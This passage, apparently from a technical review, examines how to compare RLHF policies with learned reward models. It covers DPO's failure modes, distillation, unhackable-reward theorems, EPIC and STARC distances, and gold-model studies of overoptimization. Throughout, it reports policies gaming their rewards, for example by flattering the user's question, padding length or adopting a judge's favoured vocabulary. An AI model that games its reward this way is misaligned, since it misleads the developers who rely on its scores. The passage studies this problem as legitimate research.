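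Yuan and colleagues' best scorer fits this account because it solved few of the math problems itself. How accurately a model scores answers is therefore a poor guide to how good it is as a policy. In experiments on overoptimization in DPO, implicit-reward accuracy didn't track win rate either.

### Training a policy to match an explicit reward

Another approach keeps an explicit reward model and trains the policy's implicit reward to agree with it. Fisch and colleagues call this reward model distillation, and their work was motivated by a flaw in DPO.

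DPO only requires the preferred response to become more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose the preference data for the three-answer prompt contains one comparison, which the good answer won against the bad one. Policy A predicts that result with a probability of 71%. Policy D gives the good answer 1% of the time, the bad answer 0.001% of the time and the mediocre answer otherwise. The good answer is a fiftieth as likely under D as under the reference, but the bad answer is only a twenty-thousandth as likely. D therefore predicts the comparison with a probability of 99.8% and has a much lower DPO loss than A. Its self-score is 1.14, the highest of the three policies, but its true score is 0.01.

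Fisch and colleagues prove that if every response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately, DPO pushes the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses toward infinity. This happens whatever the value of β, which affects only how quickly the gap grows. A policy can reach the minimum loss by giving the rejected responses no probability and the preferred ones almost none, with nearly all the probability on text that never appeared in the data.

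In distillation, the policy has a finite target. For two responses to the same prompt and an explicit reward model r, the loss is

( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − [ r_π(x, y₁) − r_π(x, y₂) ] )²

where r_π is the policy's implicit reward. Working with differences removes β log Z(x), as in DPO. If r is the true reward, the gap between the good and bad answers should be 2. A's gap is 0.875, for a loss of 1.26, and D's is 5.99, for a loss of 15.9. The explicit model can also score pairs that nobody has labeled. On the good and mediocre answers, A's loss is 0.67 and D's is 37.3. The policy with zero loss on every pair is the optimal one that gives the good answer 78% of the time.

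Fisch and colleagues show that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes the loss also maximizes the KL-penalized reward, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can compute the rewards once, in advance, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. In practice, though, the pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the rewards are estimates.

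Distilling an explicit reward model into policies makes their implicit rewards easier to compare, but mostly because the explicit model provides a common standard. Two policies that match the same reward model perfectly will agree on the reward gap between any two responses to a prompt, even if they have different references. Each policy's self-score will still be β times its KL divergence from its reference. If the policies share a reference and β, their distillation losses on the same set of pairs show which is closer to the optimum for that reward. But a team with the explicit model can also use it to score the policies' responses directly.

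Fisch and colleagues used a fixed reward model to compare policies in their main experiment. They trained this oracle on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, relabeled all the pairs with it, and then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across sets. They trained policies on each set with DPO, with distillation and with a rival direct method, and compared them all by the oracle's average score on new prompts.

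The oracle tended to favor longer summaries, so the hard cases were the training sets in which the shorter summary was usually preferred. On these, and on the evenly balanced set, every distilled policy beat DPO. The best method on these sets used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, and let the policy match whichever one fit best, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

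The benefit was much smaller on a dataset of helpful conversations with no artificial bias. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policy distilled from five reward models beat the supervised starting policy 65.8% of the time, against 64.2% for DPO. When the two were compared directly, the distilled policy won 49.7% of the comparisons and DPO won 46.9%.

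## Whether a fixed reward model correctly ranks policies it did not train

Fisch and colleagues ranked their policies with an oracle whose scores were the true rewards by construction. A team comparing forty checkpoints with an ordinary reward model has no such guarantee. The model's individual scores don't have to be right, but its average scores should put the checkpoints in the same order as their true average rewards.

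Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one, and r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) for the learned reward's error on one response. For two policies A and B, averaging over each policy's own responses gives

A's measured lead over B = A's true lead + [ average error on A's responses − average error on B's responses ]

A reward model error that inflates both policies' average scores equally does not affect their ranking, however large it is. The ranking is wrong when the difference in average error favors the worse policy by more than the better policy's true lead.

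A reward model can rank individual responses correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose the good, mediocre and bad answers to the earlier prompt are worth 1, 0 and −1, and a reward model scores them 1, 0.8 and −1. It ranks the answers correctly but overrates the mediocre one. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer then has a true average score of 0 and a learned average score of 0.8. A policy that gives the good answer 60% of the time and the bad answer 40% of the time averages 0.2 on both. Going by the learned scores, the team would release the first policy, which is worse.

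### The theorem on unhackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such reversals are impossible. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the functions put some two policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one function doesn't count as a reversal, so a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward function, a case they set aside as trivial. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order.

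Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set can change a little in every direction without leaving it. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other on such a set, they must be equivalent. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current step.

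The three answers show why. A policy's score is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, so shifting probability between answers changes the score in proportion. If a policy gives the mediocre answer at least 10% of the time, moving ten percentage points from that answer, six to the good answer and four to the bad one, raises the true score by 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 but changes the learned score by 0.06 − 0.08 − 0.04 = −0.06. Such a shift exists unless r̂ is a positive multiple of r plus a constant. Considering only good policies doesn't solve the problem, because the same shift is possible at a tenth of the size from a policy that gives the good answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for policies close to optimal and for policies that are almost deterministic.

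When each episode is one prompt and one response, equivalence means r̂(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + f(x), with a single positive a for all prompts. The term f(x) can vary between prompts without changing how policies rank, but a can't vary between subjects. For example, a reward model that doubles the differences between recipes, relative to those between legal answers, will misorder some pair of policies where one is better at recipes and the other is better at legal answers.

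*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by another method, which also covers learned simulators. A reward function gives every policy a score, and for each policy there is a direction of change that increases the score fastest. Two rewards are equivalent if these directions agree for every policy. Otherwise, some small change to a policy raises one score and lowers the other.

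### What a finite set of policies allows

The result is more favorable for a finite set of policies, such as forty checkpoints. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such set and any true reward, there is a non-trivial learned reward that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The 2026 paper found that this theorem also requires that the policies not all lie on a single line, as they would if they differed only in how often they gave one particular answer in place of another. Along a line, a score steadily rises, steadily falls or stays flat, so two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly the reverse order.

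The 2022 paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight policies. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable on these eight, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that values them equally causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3, it does, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more.

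The reward that ignores the kitchen was safe on the eight policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but gets 0 from this reward. Cleaning the attic on half of all days and otherwise doing nothing gets 0.5 on both, so the reward ranks it higher even though it is worth less to the owner.

The finite theorem guarantees that some imperfect reward orders the forty checkpoints correctly, but not that the team's own reward model does. Neither theorem clearly covers language models in general. A network with a few billion parameters can express only a thin subset of all possible distributions over responses, and that subset may not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without open subsets in which unhackable pairs exist and others in which they don't. It would be unwise to assume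 such pairs exist for language models, since training can change a model's behavior in an enormous number of directions.

A reward model can be hackable without any policy having exploited it. The definition counts a reversal whether or not training would ever reach the policies involved, and Skalse and colleagues consider it arguably too strict for that reason. A policy with a low learned score and a high true one does no harm if training never comes near it. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some tolerance, which is closer to what the team needs. If the model's average errors on the forty checkpoints all lie within 0.1 of one another, it correctly orders every pair with a true gap above 0.1.

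*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition of a hackable reward from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a learned reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition suits a developer who wants to know whether training will make the policy worse, but it is too weak for choosing a checkpoint, because a reward can count as not hackable while misordering every policy that beats the reference.

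### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Teams usually test how close a learned reward is to one they trust by training a policy on the learned reward and looking at what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on the learned reward goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, a reward model may have trained an excellent policy and still rank other policies poorly when they never produce its highest-scoring answer.

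Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct measure of the difference between two reward functions, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It is designed to ignore three changes that leave the best policy the same: adding a constant to all rewards, rescaling them, and potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long episode, these additions cancel except for the starting state's term, which no policy can influence. For a model that answers each prompt once, potential shaping amounts to adding an arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt.

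EPIC first removes the shaping by subtracting average rewards over a chosen spread of states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up functions over a chosen set of cases, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √( (1 − ρ)/2 )

D is 0 for identical rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the three-answer example, with equal weight on each answer, subtracting the mean from the learned rewards gives 0.73, 0.53 and −1.27. Their correlation with 1, 0 and −1 is 0.91, so D is about 0.21.

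A small EPIC distance does come with a guarantee. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, the true loss from using π_B when R_A is right is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ measures the typical size of the rewards. K says how badly the coverage distribution underweights what the two best policies do: K times its probability for any case must be at least as large as theirs. With three answers, equal weights and γ = 0, K can be 3, and the bound comes to more than 8, although the worst possible loss is 2. With equal weight on every possible text, K would be astronomically large. The bound also covers only the two best policies, and the team's checkpoints are unlikely to be among them.

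*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also raises the practical objection that EPIC removes the shaping by evaluating the learned reward on cases outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, closed most of the theoretical gaps. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics ignore what EPIC ignores, and also any change in how reward is divided among the possible next states that leaves its expected value the same. Their distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. The guarantee applies to any two policies: if the learned reward scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

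J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · ( highest possible J − lowest possible J ) · distance

where J is the true score and U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies really does go badly wrong. The price is that STARC depends on the environment, which EPIC was designed to avoid.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance between rewards correlated with the loss between the best policies at 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC metric. Estimating the distance from samples worked less well on a simulated robot arm. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had distance 0, but its estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing between reward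 models, but their values weren't meaningful.

Both distances need a trusted reward function to compare against, and outside benchmarks there isn't one. The trajectory alignment coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), needs only people's choices between pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of what a policy did. With P pairs on which the reward agrees with the person and Q on which it disagrees, the coefficient is

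(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) )

where X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y₀ those tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1. Without ties it is twice the accuracy minus one, so a reward model that agrees with people on 85% of pairs gets 0.70. For chatbots, then, it is ordinary test accuracy on another scale.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the coefficient with people designing rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's choices. For the six who saw the coefficient after each change, policies trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, though the direction is plausible. *Specifying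 Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used the coefficient to score learned rewards for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, on 500 trajectories from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. A high coefficient can't rule out that a policy trained on the learned reward would exploit a flaw in it, because those trajectories don't include that behavior.

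| | EPIC | STARC | Trajectory alignment coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Two reward functions and a coverage distribution | Two reward functions and access to the environment | One reward function and people's choices between pairs |
| What it ignores on purpose | Shift, scale, potential shaping | The same, and how reward is split among next states | The size of every reward gap |
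| What a perfect value guarantees | The same best policies | The same order for all policies | Agreement on the pairs tested |
| Value in the three-answer example | 0.21, where opposite rewards get 1 | 0.43, where opposite rewards get 2 | 1, a perfect value |

In the last row, the flawed reward model has a perfect coefficient because it ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, but it still puts two policies in the wrong order. The coefficient doesn't reflect this error because it ignores the size of the gaps.

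### When the outputs change

The most common evidence for a reward model is its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which come from older policies. Suppose a reward model adds an undeserved point to any answer that opens by praising the user's question, and the reference policy that generated the test pairs does this 1% of the time. Only about 2% of the pairs contain exactly one such answer, so getting all of them wrong would lower the model's accuracy by only about two percentage points. A policy trained against this model may learn to praise the question 60% of the time. Its average score would then include 0.6 undeserved points, while the reward model's test accuracy would not have changed.

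*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more preference pairs from the starting policy won't fix a reward model's errors on later policies' responses if the model can't represent human preferences exactly. Training concentrates such a model's errors where the data are thin. With unlimited pairs, it becomes the best possible fit to the starting policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit to a later policy's responses. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward network of four hidden units, the network was accurate around the starting policy but lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell.

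Even a small change to a policy can make a fixed reward model's scores misleading. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, stresses that a small change can shift probability onto nearby outputs that the scorer misjudges, while a large change may move the policy toward outputs that the scorer judges accurately. The paper cites a production system whose model parameters stayed fixed. An automatic revision to the system's prompt adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge favored, and the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

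### Judges that test well and train badly

Raychev and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that test accuracy can mislead. Their policies learned to write stories from the verdicts of a separate judge. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. They used it to label pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Half of the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict ("thinking"), and half gave only the verdict ("answer-only").

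At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on held-out pairs of stories, so anyone choosing a judge by test accuracy would have picked a thinking one. But training with the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The table gives the difference between the two policies' highest gold ratings, in Elo points.

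| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the policy trained by the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the match results, so repeating the training runs could change the leads by more than the intervals suggest.

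The same reversal appeared within a single judge's training. A thinking judge of 4 billion parameters reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The best choice of judge also depended on when the policy stopped training. The policy trained with one fully trained thinking judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

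The thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether reasoning itself makes judges easier to exploit. It also measures how well a judge trains policies, whereas the team wants to rank policies the judge didn't train. A judge that trains policies badly is unreliable on the responses its own training produces, but it could still correctly rank forty checkpoints that trained on something else. Accuracy on old pairs didn't predict reliability on new responses for any judge tested, and that finding does apply to the team's case.

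The gold model has the same problem. It agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time on human stories, but in the experiment it rated stories written by the policies. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated answer-only run had the same opening line. A gold model that scores stories singly or in pairs can't detect this repetition, but a person who read twenty of them would notice it.

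### Metrics that became training targets

Translation researchers have faced this question with learned metrics, which are effectively reward models. COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, and researchers use them to compare systems. Developers then began to optimize their systems for such metrics. One simple method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, samples many candidate translations and keeps the one that scores best on average when compared with the others.

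*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) used a learned metric called BLEURT to choose among a model's candidate translations. Human raters judged the chosen translations significantly better than the model's ordinary output, even though BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words, scored them lower. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) applied the same method to COMET, another learned metric, to see which errors it missed. COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and extra training data aimed at the problem didn't fully fix it.

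The same pattern appears in image generation, where PickScore, HPS and ImageReward learn from people's judgments of generated images. *ImageReward* (2023) offers its scorer as an automatic metric for image generators and also tunes a generator against it. Human evaluators preferred the tuned generator to the alternatives in the paper.

Optimizing against a learned metric can produce improvements that people confirm, but it biases later comparisons made with that metric. If one translation system chooses its outputs by COMET score and another doesn't, COMET will overstate the first system's lead, because part of that lead comes from errors COMET doesn't penalize. The first system may still be better, but measuring by how much requires human judgments or a different metric.

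### Held-out models and shared pretraining

The obvious remedy is to score the policies with a reward model that none of them trained against, as Meta did with its second, more general reward model for Llama 2. Training favors outputs that its reward model overrates. A held-out model is less likely to overrate the same outputs, but it may share some errors if the two models learned from similar preference data or started from the same language model.

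As with a panel of judges, the held-out model's usefulness depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' errors. Suppose these errors are equally large on average and roughly follow a joint normal distribution. If a policy has gained 0.6 points by exploiting the first model, its held-out score will be inflated by about 0.6ρ points on average. This inflation is zero at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.7 it is 0.42 points, which the team will take as confirmation that the policy improved.

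Gleave and colleagues suggested that where no true reward is available, developers could group reward models by their distance from one another and put more trust in the larger groups, since several methods have arrived at the same result. This reasoning is sound only if the methods make independent errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* using ensembles of reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as one would expect if pretraining is a source of shared errors. But even separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases all the members made similar mistakes.

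Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their own study is exposed to this problem. The gold model, the judges and the policies all come from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model is also answer-only. They suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their base models when the text is unfamiliar. If so, some of the answer-only judges' advantage would come from sharing those preferences with the gold model and would have little to do with the stories. They propose comparing the gold model with its untuned base model on the same early and late responses, but haven't done so.

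The researchers ran one check with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared the best outputs of the answer-only and thinking runs on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The answer-only runs' gold ratings are 135 and 269 points higher, which predicts that they would win about 68% and 82% of the comparisons, or some 60 out of 80. They won 42, with 17 in one setting and 25 in the other. The 95% interval for the overall rate is 42% to 63%, so the check doesn't show which kind of run is better, but any lead under the new judge is clearly smaller than predicted. Some shrinkage is expected because the researchers had picked the outputs for their high gold ratings. A judge from a different model family, or a few human readers, would be a stronger test.

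A scorer trained differently from a conventional reward model might make different mistakes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called POLAR. It is pretrained without human preferences, on responses from a large pool of language models, to tell whether two responses came from the same model. It is then aligned with human standards using a small number of responses that people have ranked. POLAR scores a response by its resemblance to a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter version was 5.8 points more accurate at predicting preferences than a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters. Dou and colleagues also note that judges made from language models inherit those models' biases. They didn't measure whether POLAR's errors are independent of an ordinary reward model's, which a team would want to know before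 using it as a check. POLAR also needs a good reference answer for every prompt, and it will penalize an excellent answer that takes a different approach from the reference.

### Refitting the reward model to the current policy

Ackermann and colleagues try to repair the reward model itself, without new labels. Their method reweights the old preference pairs so that they stand in for the responses the current policy would write. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and π the current one, a pair gets the weight

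w = [ π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x) ] / [ π₁(y_w|x) · π₁(y_l|x) ]

A pair counts four times if each of its responses is twice as likely under the current policy as under the policy that generated it. With enough data, refitting the reward model with these weights gives the best fit to the current policy's responses. The team doesn't have to sample new responses, because it can compute the weights from the probabilities the two policies assign to the existing ones.

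The weakness is that probabilities of long texts differ enormously between policies, so a few pairs can outweigh all the rest. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights drastically by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that is e^100 times as likely under the current policy then counts only about 1.1 times as much as one whose likelihood hasn't changed.

In practice, training alternates between updating the policy on 100,000 samples and refitting the reward model, and each time the reference policy in the KL penalty is reset to the latest policy. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way to summarize Reddit posts won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries after three stages, against 62.9% for standard PPO and 43.7% for DPO. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, the win rate was 70.4%, against 57.0% for PPO.

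It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the better reward model. In a separate comparison with a single run per method, PPO had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving only the reference policy, with the original reward model, gave 67.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't need a refitted reward model. That fits with the weights being so close to one another. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

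Refitting the reward model gives up the fixed scale for comparing policies, as retraining did between rounds of Llama 2. A team could restore a common scale by refitting one model to a mixture of all forty checkpoints' responses and scoring them all with it. But if a forty-first checkpoint produces responses the mixture doesn't cover, the team has to refit again, and the forty old scores can't be compared with the new ones. The method also requires the probabilities of the policy that wrote the preference data, which rules out most public datasets with responses from many models.

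For most of their comparisons of training methods, Ackermann and colleagues scored the finished policies with another team's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which they kept frozen. They didn't use any of their own refitted models to decide which method was best.

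## Gold reward models as substitutes for human judgment in experiments

To find when a policy starts exploiting its reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's answers throughout training. Gao and colleagues' experiments treat the scores of a fixed gold reward model as the true quality, as do many later measurements of overoptimization. The gold model's ranking of policies is therefore correct by definition, though people might rank them differently.

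### The design, step by step

Gao and colleagues started with a GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human demonstrations. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred. They then trained the proxy reward models on these labels, as a developer would train a reward model on human labels.

Next, they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and returns whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest. They did not use the gold model for this optimization, only to score the results.

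Human labels would have cost too much because the differences between policies are small, so each measurement needs many labels, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. In a later experiment of the same kind, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on a single high-end chip. At a minute per answer, people would need more than 200,000 hours to judge all 12.5 million.

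A gold model that scores every answer also lets researchers reuse the answers. Suppose a policy has written four answers to a prompt, and a researcher wants to estimate the expected gold score of best-of-2, which selects the answer with the higher proxy score from a pair. Of the six possible pairs, the answer with the highest proxy score is selected from three, the second-highest from two and the third-highest from one. The estimate is the average of those three answers' gold scores, weighted by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The same four answers can also be used for best-of-3 and best-of-4.

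### The rise and fall of the gold score

The researchers measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Describe each answer by u, the share of the starting policy's answers that the proxy scores lower. For one random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has the density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average of log( n·u^(n−1) ) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so

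KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the best of 1,000 answers has a divergence of about 5.9 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, set to 0 for the starting policy, follows two simple formulas:

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to measured gold scores, separately for each method. In both formulas, a determines how quickly the gold score rises, and b determines how strongly the curve bends downward.

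The gold score peaks where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that distance a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·d. The table shows both peaks for invented constants.

| | Best-of-n, with a = 1 and b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 |
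|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 5 | 20 |

Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 6.25 nats at about n = 1,400. Its gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance.

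A fitted curve is weak evidence if researchers choose its shape after seeing all the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. They trust the reinforcement-learning formula less for tiny changes to a policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. This limits the practical use of the formulas, since a developer without a gold model sees only proxy scores and can't fit the coefficients a and b.

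Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]. With equal variances, the gold score is expected to rise half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has seen only cases in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

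### Data, model size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With 90,000 training comparisons, b fell smoothly as the proxies grew, and for reinforcement learning a single value of a worked for all sizes. The height of the reinforcement-learning peak is sensitive to b. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles it, from 1.48 to about 3.0.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak support for this.

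Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. These were the only two sizes tested.

The KL penalty result fits standard practice less well. The penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score. It kept the policy from moving further, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

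Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n because it builds each update on the previous one, and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with log n. A budget of 10 nats might therefore take best-of-n past its peak gold score when reinforcement learning has barely begun to optimize. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

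### Ensembles of proxies

Researchers can test remedies for overoptimization cheaply with a gold model, because it can score any policy. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of proxy reward models by rebuilding the gold-model design from public models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

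Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose four proxies give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4. The mean is 1.6, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.88. If all five give another answer 1.2, the first answer ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher under both of the more cautious rules.

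With best-of-n and noisy labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single proxy. The mean still led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules didn't at any n up to 12,500. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably.

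Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, using one network with three output layers. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues found that tuning a policy to one reward model may not raise its score under another trained on the same data. Ensembles make use of such disagreement, but they can't correct an error that all their members share. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested an ensemble of two proxies with different pretraining, one based on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.2, and rewarded the lower of their two scores. The different pretraining should have reduced shared errors, but the policy's answers grew to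 728 tokens on average, and AI judges preferred them to the starting policy's answers 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on a single proxy. The researchers ran the ensemble only twice, with much smaller models than developers use, but the result is a reason not to assume that the ensemble gains hold outside the original setup.

### Training in rounds

Developers often collect new labels on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model before continuing, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this practice. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and a and b stay the same in each round, the final gold score is

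k · (d/k) · [ a − b·log(d/k) ] = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Splitting the distance d into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gold score. In the invented example, splitting a distance of 7.4 into four rounds would raise the score from about 1.5 to 3.5.

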